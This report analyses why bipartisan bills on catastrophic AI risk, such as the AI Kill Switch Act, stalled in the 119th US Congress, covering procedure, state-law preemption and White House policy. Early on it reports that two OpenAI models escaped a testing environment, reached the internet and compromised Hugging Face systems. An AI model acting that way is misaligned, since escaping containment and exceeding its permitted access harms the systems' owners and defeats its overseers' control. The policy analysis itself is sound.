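# Why bipartisan bills on catastrophic AI risk stalled in the 119th Congress, 2025–2026

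## The bills in question and how Congress stops a bill

The 119th United States Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027, with Republicans in control of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the White House. Members of both parties have jointly sponsored bills against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning mass deaths, large-scale cyberattacks, or a system that its operators can no longer control. As of 4 December 2026, no known federal law required the developers of the most capable systems to test them for such dangers, report accidents or keep the means to shut the systems down.

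Pressure to act grew during 2026. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September the heads of three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for more government oversight. President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not* (2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House.

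### Which bills count

A catastrophic-risk bill is one whose main purpose is to prevent the most capable AI systems from causing mass casualties, large-scale cyber harm or harm through loss of human control. Bills often define these systems, usually called frontier models, by the computing power used to train them. The term "catastrophic-risk bill" covers five kinds of measure.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), would make testing mandatory and set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. A narrower bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley (Republican, Iowa) introduced in May 2025 with Democratic cosponsors, would protect whistleblowers at AI companies from retaliation for reporting dangers or violations.

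Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu's office, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), says the bill would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model's operations, cut off users and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency steps in proportion to the threat, from limiting a model's capabilities to shutting it down completely. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the department and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The bill would generally cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies that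 earn at least $500 million a year from them. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

Bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, are the most drastic measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced one on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from his office describes a new agency to monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who evade the prohibitions. The bill addresses catastrophic risk but is not bipartisan, since Sanders's partner in the House, Greg Casar of Texas, is a Democrat. Its failure in a Republican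 Congress would need little explanation.

Some bills are borderline cases under the definition. On the day Sanders announced his ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (Republican, New York) introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. The bill addresses loss of control, but its guidelines would be voluntary, as Common Dreams noted in comparing the two proposals, so its passage would not fill the gap in federal law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is borderline because its federal tracking would cover civil liberties and labour protections as well as national security. It belongs in the group because its sponsors justify it mainly by the risks of frontier models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*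 (Solender, 2026) also lists the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill to regulate AI from Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (Republican, California).

Child-safety bills and chip-export bills are useful comparisons for the bills on catastrophic risk. Child-safety bills address harms that parents can already see, and many would regulate the same industry. If they stalled too, the remoteness of catastrophic risk is probably not the only reason the catastrophic-risk bills did. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed a bill to prohibit AI-generated child pornography as "introduced" on 16 June 2026, in the Congress's second year, which is an early sign that child-safety bills may have stalled. Chip-export bills would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals. They put the cost on chip makers instead of model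 developers, and fear of losing to China helps their chances. Their progress can therefore help distinguish real concern about China from a general reluctance to burden American companies.

### The path of a bill

Most bills fail without being voted down. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

| Stage | What the bill needs | Who can stop it |
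|---|---|---|
| Referral | Assignment to the committee or committees with authority over its subject | Almost no one, though the assignment decides which chair controls the bill |
| Committee agenda | A place on the chair's schedule | The committee chair |
| Markup (the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it) | A majority of the committee | The committee's majority |
| House floor | Time on the schedule, then two-thirds of votes under a fast procedure or a simple majority under a special rule | The Speaker and majority leaders; the Rules Committee |
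| Senate floor | Unanimous consent, or sixty votes to end debate | One senator in the first case, forty-one in the second; the majority leader in practice |
| Agreement between the chambers | Identical text in both | Either chamber, or the negotiators |
| Presidential action | A signature, or ten days (Sundays excepted) without a veto | The President, unless two-thirds of each chamber override him |

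In the House, the Speaker refers bills to committees on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (Oleszek, 2023) reports that the House follows this advice in virtually every case. A bill's drafting still affects which committees receive it. The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. The House can divide a bill among several committees, each working only on its own part. A measure like the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives orders to Homeland Security but also involves the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, may therefore have to satisfy more than one chair.

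Every committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and the chair chooses among them. A chair can stop a bill by leaving it off the schedule, without arguing against it or putting it to a vote. The chair can also bring a new draft to the markup in place of a bill that members have introduced, so a subject may advance while the best-known bill on it does not. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the text to win a majority, so when a bill doesn't get one, the chair may be blocking a popular bill or the bill may lack the votes. A bill can advance without a hearing, and many bills that get one go no further. Subcommittees can work on a bill but cannot send it to the floor.

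Once a committee reports a bill, it goes on a calendar, where many bills stay until the Congress ends. House leaders can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. This suits bills with wide support in both parties, which need little from the leadership except a place on the schedule. For more contested bills, the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate. It has nine members from the majority and four from the minority, and generally acts for the leadership. A majority of the House can force a vote without the Speaker's agreement by signing a discharge petition, and in 2025 members used one to pass the Epstein Files Transparency Act. Joshua Tauberer, who runs the bill-tracking site GovTrack, called the episode incredibly significant in *Congress's productive 2025* (Tauberer 2025), because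 setting the floor schedule is the Speaker's most important job.

Individual members have more power to stop a bill in the Senate than in the House. The Senate's quickest procedure is unanimous consent, which lets it take up or pass a bill at once if no senator objects. A senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling the leader in advance that they would object, and often the request for consent is then never made. The kill-switch measure that Senator John Kennedy (Republican, Louisiana) planned to offer in September 2026 needed unanimous consent to advance.

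The alternative is cloture, the procedure for ending debate. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If sixty senators agree, up to thirty more hours of consideration follow before a final vote by simple majority. Senators can also debate the motion to bring up a bill, so a contested bill may go through this sequence twice. Neither party has sixty seats in the 119th Congress, and even a bill with sixty supporters needs a majority leader willing to give it days of floor time. Special rules exempt certain budget measures from the filibuster, the use of extended debate to block a vote, and Republicans passed their large tax and spending bill of 2025 that way. A duty to test AI models is not mainly a budget matter, so it would fit poorly under those rules.

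Sponsors often try to avoid the whole path by attaching their text to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, most often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on military policy. The act that Congress passed in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages, and Tauberer counted 40 other bills inside it, on subjects as far from defence as police first-aid kits. The Senate is usually the easier place to start because amendments there need not concern the subject of the bill, while House rules require that they do unless the leadership waives the requirement. The few members who negotiate the final text can still leave a provision out, and if they produce a conference report (the formal compromise between the chambers), nobody can amend it on the floor to put the provision back.

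The President can influence a bill long before he could veto it. Overrides are so rare that Congress typically adjusts to his position before it passes anything. He can therefore stop a bill that never reaches his desk, and the only visible sign may be that a committee chair held no markup or the Speaker gave the bill no floor time. This makes it hard to tell from a single bill's fate whether White House opposition or committee control stopped it. Looking at what chairs and leaders did when the President's position changed helps separate the two.

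### How often bills become law

The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, enacted 274 bills and resolutions, according to GovTrack's database. The Pennsylvania news site TribLive reported in March 2026 that this was the lowest total in GovTrack's figures, which begin in 1973. Rogers (2025), writing for the tracking company BillTrack50, counted 19,316 measures introduced in that Congress, so about 1.4 per cent were enacted. Rogers gave a success rate of 3.3 per cent, but he counted 636 bills as "passed", presumably including measures that never became law.

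President Joe Biden signed 365 bills in the 117th Congress (2021–2023), according to Washington State University's *Congress has been historically unproductive. How did we get here?* That is about 2 per cent of the 17,817 introduced, a total given by the trade association AFSA. But AFSA's *Being a Bill on the Hill is Tough* (2023) reports that 1,234 of those measures, or 7 per cent, became law. The most likely reason for the gap is that AFSA also counted bills whose text was included in other laws. GovTrack similarly links a bill to an enacted one that includes at least about a third of its provisions, as Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law* explains. By that measure, Tauberer found 196 bills enacted in 2025, compared with 61 by the usual count.

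The 7 per cent figure is the fairer benchmark for AI bills, since few sponsors would mind seeing their text pass inside a defence act. Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told TribLive that a serious legislator "can't have an ego about how it gets passed". The measure is generous, though, because it counts a bill as passed if a third of its provisions become law, and that third might include the study and the advisory board but leave out the duty to test.

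All these percentages are shares of totals that include resolutions, many of which cannot make law, and bills that nobody expected to pass. Washington Monthly wrote of the 113th Congress (2013–2015) that many bills "aren't intended to be laws; they're press releases", and that many others die in one Congress and become law in the next. A bill whose sponsors work hard for it probably has better odds than average, but these counts don't measure how much better.

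Most laws Congress enacts are small. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists 77 laws for the second session of the 119th Congress up to 23 November 2026, and 54 of them are one or two pages long, covering matters such as land transfers, extensions of existing programmes and medals. No title on the list mentions AI, although the title of a long act often doesn't reflect everything in it. Congress could still pass large laws on matters other than spending, as it did with a 139-page housing act in July 2026.

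The 119th Congress was also not unusually slow by recent standards. It had enacted 149 laws with about six weeks to go, including the 72 on the National Archives' *119th Congress* list for the first session. In March, TribLive had projected about 130 for the whole term. With two weeks left in the previous Congress, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* found only 137 public laws on the Archives' list, half the eventual 274. Part of that jump may reflect a delay in assigning numbers to new laws, but much of it was a real rush at the end. Presidents can also sign bills after a Congress has ended. The Congressional Data Coalition's *More on counting laws and discrepancies in the Resume of Congressional Activity* notes that 43 bills from the 112th Congress became law between 10 and 14 January 2013, a week or more after it ended. The lame-duck session,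 the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, can therefore still change the outcome for AI bills.

Five bipartisan bills have come up so far: Hawley–Blumenthal, Grassley's, Lieu–Moran, Trahan–Obernolte and Gottheimer–Lawler. If each had an independent 7 per cent chance of becoming law, all five would fail about 70 per cent of the time, and at 2 per cent each, about 90 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the bills are neither average nor independent. Still, it means that the absence of a new law is weak evidence of any special obstacle to AI legislation. The stage at which each bill stopped and who could have moved it forward are better evidence.

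A bill's odds may also change after a crisis. Solender points out that cross-party cooperation on large matters now tends to follow one, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that the 117th Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 could have been such a moment, and the months after it are the best test of his remark.

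### What the 119th Congress inherited

The 118th Congress discussed AI at length but passed no binding rules. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. He also called on Congress to legislate. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office in January 2025, as any president can, and Congress had passed no law to replace it.

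The main Senate effort was a bipartisan working group led by Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then majority leader. According to the Associated Press, its May 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards around it, but "there was little follow up". The report had no bill attached and left its recommendations for committees to carry out, so they depended on the committee chairs. Schumer lost control of the Senate's agenda when Republicans took the majority in January 2025.

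Bills in the 118th Congress also stalled. In November 2023, Senators John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) introduced one that would have required risk assessments and certification for AI systems in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it never got a floor vote. It was not a catastrophic-risk bill in the strict sense, because it regulated uses of AI rather than the most capable models as such. A bipartisan bill that Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced in December 2024 was closer to one. It would have created a federal office to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. He introduced it about two weeks before the Congress ended and he retired, which left no time for a markup. Hawley and Blumenthal had published a framework for AI legislation in September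 2023 that included a licensing body, but they had not written it as a bill, so no committee could vote on it.

Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, and sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce them, with a new number and a new committee referral. Most of the lawmakers involved returned, so the 119th Congress began with members who knew the subject and were willing to work across party lines. Thune became majority leader, with more say than anyone over what reaches the Senate floor, and by September 2026 he and Klobuchar were talking about legislation again. Hawley and Blumenthal, who were already interested in the subject, introduced a bill. Obernolte and Lieu, who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI that reported in December 2024, each became a lead sponsor of one of the House bills.

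### The competing explanations

Lawmakers, reporters and advocates have offered several reasons why this was not enough. They overlap, but each leads one to expect something different.

- Committee chairs and party leaders control the agenda, and if that was the obstacle (Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press it was "very much a leadership issue"), then bills with enough support to pass should have waited without a markup or floor time, and moved when their sponsors found a way round the person in charge.
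- White House opposition predicts that Republican leaders held back for as long as Trump objected and began to act soon after he softened.
- Industry lobbying predicts that bills stalled where AI companies opposed them and advanced where the companies asked for rules.
- Competition with China, which the White House cited against heavy regulation according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, should have held up bills that burden American developers while it helped bills to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.
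- The priority of child safety predicts that child-safety bills took up the committee time and the votes, and became law while catastrophic-risk bills waited.
- The dispute over state laws predicts that negotiations broke down over preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, even between members who agreed on testing and reporting.
- The ordinary difficulty of passing anything, which Senator Rick Scott (Republican, Florida) had in mind when he asked "So you think we're going to get AI done?", predicts that catastrophic-risk bills did about as well as other bipartisan bills and stopped at the same stages.
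- Symbolic interest, or position-taking (sponsoring a bill for the public stance it shows, whatever its chance of becoming law), predicts that sponsors announced their bills and then spent little effort or political capital on getting them through.

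## The White House and the fight over state AI laws, January 2025 to March 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending developers' duty to share safety-test results. Biden's order was one of 78 orders and memoranda rescinded by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The preamble cites diversity programmes, the border and climate policy as reasons for the rescissions, but does not mention AI.

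Trump set out his own policy three days later in the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told agencies to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that could hinder American "global AI dominance", and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Neither order contains a request to Congress or mentions catastrophic risk. In early 2025, Trump had therefore removed the executive version of a testing duty and proposed nothing in its place, but he had not yet opposed any bill to put one into law.

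### The ban on enforcing state AI laws

State legislatures had moved faster than Congress. By May 2025 states and localities had enacted or were considering about 1,000 AI measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. House Republicans responded by adding a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, usually called the moratorium, to Trump's tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, along party lines (National Law Review, 2025). The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214.

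The main clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The law firm DLA Piper analysed a slightly different wording that applied only to systems "entered into interstate commerce", which would still have covered nearly every commercial AI product. Both versions had limited exceptions and set no federal standard to replace the state laws.

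Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, led the opposition there. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, pointed out that states could still pass AI laws but would have little reason to if they could not enforce them. Her list of laws at risk included Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination, California's disclosure rules for AI-generated content and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against imitation. It also covered parts of 17 states' privacy laws, including those of Texas, Indiana and Nebraska, so the moratorium threatened laws in Republican states too. Nothing on the list dealt with mass casualties, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. The fight that followed was about consumer protection, children and the powers of the states.

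Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. "AI doesn't understand state borders," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, according to Fortune (2025), though he doubted that the House's ban could get through Senate procedure. He had reason to doubt it, because the Byrd Rule requires every provision of a budget bill that avoids the filibuster to have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on enforcing state laws has almost no effect on either.

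Cruz, who had suggested a moratorium at a hearing in May, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Under the text he released on 5 June, states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. The Senate parliamentarian concluded that this version complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, for Now*.

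Cruz's supporters and opponents disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states with AI rules would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell maintained that the text still put the whole $42.45 billion programme at risk, and Neenan (2025), in Broadband Breakfast, also described the provision as tying AI policy to that programme. If they were right, a state that kept its AI laws might lose money it was already planning to spend, not just a share of the new fund.

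Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against it, along with organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a press secretary in Trump's first term, led the Republican governors' letter to Congress. Parents whose children had died also asked senators to remove the provision, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Democrats on the Commerce Committee wrote on 11 June to ask for a markup of the committee's part of the bill. A week later, Cantwell held a public discussion with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the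 attorneys general of their two states.

Blackburn was the Republican whom Cruz most needed to win over. On the last weekend of June they agreed on a compromise that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image or likeness. But under the exemptions, states could apply their general laws to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it, as Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains. A company facing a child-safety law could have argued that the law was too burdensome to qualify, so the protection Blackburn had negotiated might have depended on how a court read those words.

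Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that she cited "problems with the language", while Cruz said that outside interests had opposed the deal. He blamed China, California's Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Susan Collins (Republican, Maine) and Ed Markey (Democrat, Massachusetts) in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, during a long series of votes on amendments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's wider bill, cast the only vote against it.

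### What the 99–1 vote measured

Cruz voted to strike his own provision, so the 99 votes for removal plainly included senators who wanted to preempt state laws. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how many senators objected to preemption, though Cantwell still hoped that it would lead to a federal framework. With all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus united, removal needed only four of the 53 Republicans, and Blackburn and Collins had already signed the amendment. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributed the outcome to a "small rebellion" among Republicans. Once the compromise had collapsed, a senator who liked the ban had little to gain by voting for a provision that was about to lose and that 17 Republican governors opposed.

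Senators who objected to the moratorium had different reasons. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules and others worried about popular internet grants. Others cited deepfakes, jobs or states' rights, and Blackburn's main concerns were children and privacy. A senator could hold any of these views and still oppose making AI companies test their models.

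The 1 July vote was good evidence that a coalition could block federal AI policy, but no evidence that it could write one. A majority can delete a clause even if its members dislike it for different reasons. To pass a law, they must agree on which systems it covers, which agency enforces it, what penalties apply and what happens to state law. The differences among the 99 senators did not matter in that vote, but they would have mattered a great deal in a negotiation over a testing law.

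It did show that Republican senators would abandon a provision their governors opposed, even though their own committee chair had written it and the President badly wanted the bill that contained it. It also showed that a ban offering nothing in exchange could not pass even when it needed only a simple majority. After July 2025, supporters of preemption had to offer something in return or bypass Congress, and the administration first tried to bypass Congress.

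### The Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, three weeks after the vote. According to the unofficial copy in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the federal government should not direct AI-related funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but should respect their right to pass "prudent laws". The administration told agencies to consider a state's AI regulation when awarding discretionary money. In *Trump's Plan for AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) connected this to the defeated moratorium, and left open whether an executive-branch effort would meet the same resistance.

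The Action Plan also contains the administration's most direct discussion of catastrophic risk. It says the most powerful systems might soon pose "novel national security risks" in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes research into how models work and how to control them. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, and for the government to prepare for AI failures in critical services.

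Staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, welcomed several of these proposals and argued in a commentary that giving the government the people, expertise and authority to guard against such risks should be a bipartisan priority. However, the recommendations were for federal agencies, and the evaluations depended on developers' cooperation. The plan came closest to a binding safety rule when it called for requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It called for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises, but it placed no equivalent duty on AI developers.

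The administration therefore agreed with much of what sponsors of catastrophic-risk bills said about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. A bill to permanently authorize CAISI's testing would have been consistent with the plan, but the administration did not ask Congress to pass one.

### The defence bill and the December order

Efforts to preempt state AI laws resumed in November 2025, when Trump publicly urged Congress to set a single federal AI standard, either in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 or in a separate bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption to the defence bill. Republicans as well as Democrats objected, and in early December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the right place for it. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) later listed the attempt among the year's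 failures.

Senate procedure probably made this attempt harder than the one in July. The NDAA is not a budget bill, so ending debate on it took sixty votes, more than Republicans had. Republicans who had defended state laws in July still had reason to do so. A contested rider can endanger the bill that carries it, so negotiators had strong reasons to avoid a fight over AI in a defense bill. The act included forty other bills, so leaders were not rejecting all unrelated measures. But preemption had determined opponents in both parties, and its supporters had still not agreed on federal rules that might have won over some of those opponents.

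On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he presented as a stopgap until a national standard existed. The main steps, and who was to take them, were these:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to make the states on it ineligible for some of their BEAD money, so far as federal law allowed.
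- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's having no conflicting AI law, or agreeing not to enforce it.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the first three steps relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold funding. The broadband condition resembled the one that senators had removed in July. The recommendation to Congress was the first request for legislation on the subject in the administration's main AI documents. Trump instructed his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data centre matters, or states' own use of AI. State laws on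 catastrophic risk had no such exemption, and the order does not mention catastrophic risk.

The order could still affect state laws on frontier models. Trump asked the commerce secretary to identify state laws whose reporting requirements might violate the First Amendment, and the main state measures on frontier models rely on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. A federal standard might have required similar reporting, but the order left its content to the Commission, and a standard adopted mainly to displace state laws could have been very weak.

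### The March 2026 framework

The White House published the legislative recommendation on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Officials said they hoped to turn it into "legislation that the President can sign", according to GovCIO Media's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* stresses that the recommendations were not binding, but Congress now had a fuller account of what the administration wanted.

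The framework has seven parts, covering subjects including child safety, electricity prices, copyright, free speech and education. In one recommendation, on the most capable models, the administration asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had enough technical capacity to understand those models' capabilities and the security concerns they raised, and to plan for them, including by consulting developers. It did not ask for mandatory testing, incident reporting or any power to stop a model. It also recommended that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

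The recommendations on state laws were much more detailed. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their control over where data centres are built, and their rules for their own use of AI. But the administration wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". It also wanted Congress to bar states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

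Laws against catastrophic risk apply mainly to developers, because the main precautions are testing a model, securing it and being able to shut it down. The administration therefore offered to leave alone most of the state laws that Republican opponents of preemption had sought to protect in 2025, and asked Congress to override those most similar to the catastrophic-risk bills. In return, supporters of catastrophic-risk laws would get better-informed security agencies.

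Although Blackburn led the revolt of July 2025, she was willing to give up some state laws. Two days before the framework appeared, she released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found that it generally followed the administration's priorities, except on copyright, the liability of AI developers and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, described her draft in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) as the clearest example of how the framework could become statutory text. In 2025 Cruz had offered a pause on state laws with some exemptions, whereas Blackburn's draft would have replaced state laws with federal obligations.

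### Why preemption was hard to trade

By 2026 both sides could see a possible deal. Republicans such as Cruz could accept some federal safety rules if a single national standard replaced the state ones. Most Democrats, and some Republicans, might have traded state laws for strong federal protection but refused to trade them for weak rules. When Cruz objected to a Democratic testing bill on the Senate floor in September 2026, he said that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

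Both sides wanted a national law, but a deal was possible only if some federal standard was strict enough for the defenders of state laws to give up those laws and light enough for Cruz and the White House to prefer it to the existing patchwork. There may have been no such standard, because the strictest one Cruz and the White House would accept could have been weaker than the weakest one the defenders would accept.

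Both limits could move. When a state passes a strong AI law, its defenders have more to lose and ask for more, but the industry and its allies also have more reason to settle, because the patchwork of state laws costs them more. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports mandatory audits, emphasised the second effect in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). She said that state laws were putting pressure on Congress and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. The December order worked in the opposite direction, because Republicans would have less reason to accept safety rules in exchange for preemption if the Justice Department could defeat state laws in court or agencies could persuade states to stop enforcing them.

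Defenders of state laws also had reason to distrust an offer of federal rules in exchange for preemption. Preemption can take effect as soon as a bill becomes law, while a duty to test models means little until an agency has written standards, hired experts and begun to enforce it. That agency would have answered to a president who wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, so defenders would have had to trade state laws for federal rules that the administration could weaken later. Congress could reduce that risk by delaying preemption until the federal rules were working, or by making it expire after a few years. The June 2025 compromise shortened the ban on state laws and added exemptions, but it included no federal rules to replace the laws it would have blocked.

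The dispute over preemption could hold up testing bills even though they did not need to address state laws. Without preemption, a bill was likely to lose the support of Cruz, whose committee controlled the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Adding it was likely to lose votes among Democrats and among Republicans who defended the states, possibly including senators who strongly favoured testing.

The case for preemption is nevertheless strongest for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model released in one state can cause harm in all of them, and no state can match the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. If AI development is too important to national security for states to regulate, that is also a good reason for federal regulation. The administration used this argument to justify displacing state rules but not to support federal ones. Some safety advocates might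 have accepted preemption in exchange for a strict federal testing law, but the March framework did not offer one.

AP reported on 4 December 2026 that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption. But that disagreement cannot explain every failure. Grassley's whistleblower bill had not become law either, even though it does not require Congress to settle what states may do about AI development.

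### How far White House opposition explains the inaction

No catastrophic-risk bill reached Trump's desk, so any effect his opposition had would have come earlier, through committee chairs and leaders who expected him to object. The four policy documents issued after the repeal gave them reason to expect this. Over fourteen months, the administration asked Congress to restrain the states and avoid creating a new regulator, but never asked it to impose a safety duty on developers. Republican leaders had limited floor time and little reason to use it on a bill that was not part of the President's framework.

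However, Trump could not make Congress pass the AI policy he wanted. Congress refused to give the administration preemption in July 2025 and again in December, although Republicans controlled both chambers. Sanders even called the first defeat a win for "President Trump's one, big beautiful bill", so Republicans could resist the policy without presenting themselves as his opponents. Governors were also asking them to resist, which made it much easier than defying him over a testing law would have been, since few Republican officials were demanding one at the time. These refusals don't show whether he could have blocked an AI bill he opposed.

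In the previous Congress, the Thune–Klobuchar bill and Romney's bill both stalled even though Biden had asked Congress to legislate. Republicans held the House then, so the president's support did not mean the rest of the government was supportive. Still, those bills failed without opposition from the White House, which suggests that removing Trump's opposition would not have been enough on its own to pass the later bills.

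His opposition should also have affected some bills more than others. A power to shut down models or a mandatory testing programme conflicts with a minimally burdensome standard much more than whistleblower protection does. If the White House had been the main obstacle, Grassley's whistleblower bill, available since May 2025, should have advanced further than the stricter bills. One bill is weak evidence, but committee control or the ordinary difficulty of passing any bill explains its failure at least as well as White House opposition does.

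The President's influence is hardest to separate from Cruz's. The two held similar views on preemption and the burden of regulation, so a bill that stalled in the Commerce Committee would have looked the same whether Cruz was following the White House or acting on his own convictions. Trump's position did not clearly change between January 2025 and March 2026, so there was no clear shift for Cruz to follow or resist. Trump moved a little in September 2026, when he signed a voluntary accord with AI executives that said it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

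## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 to September 2026

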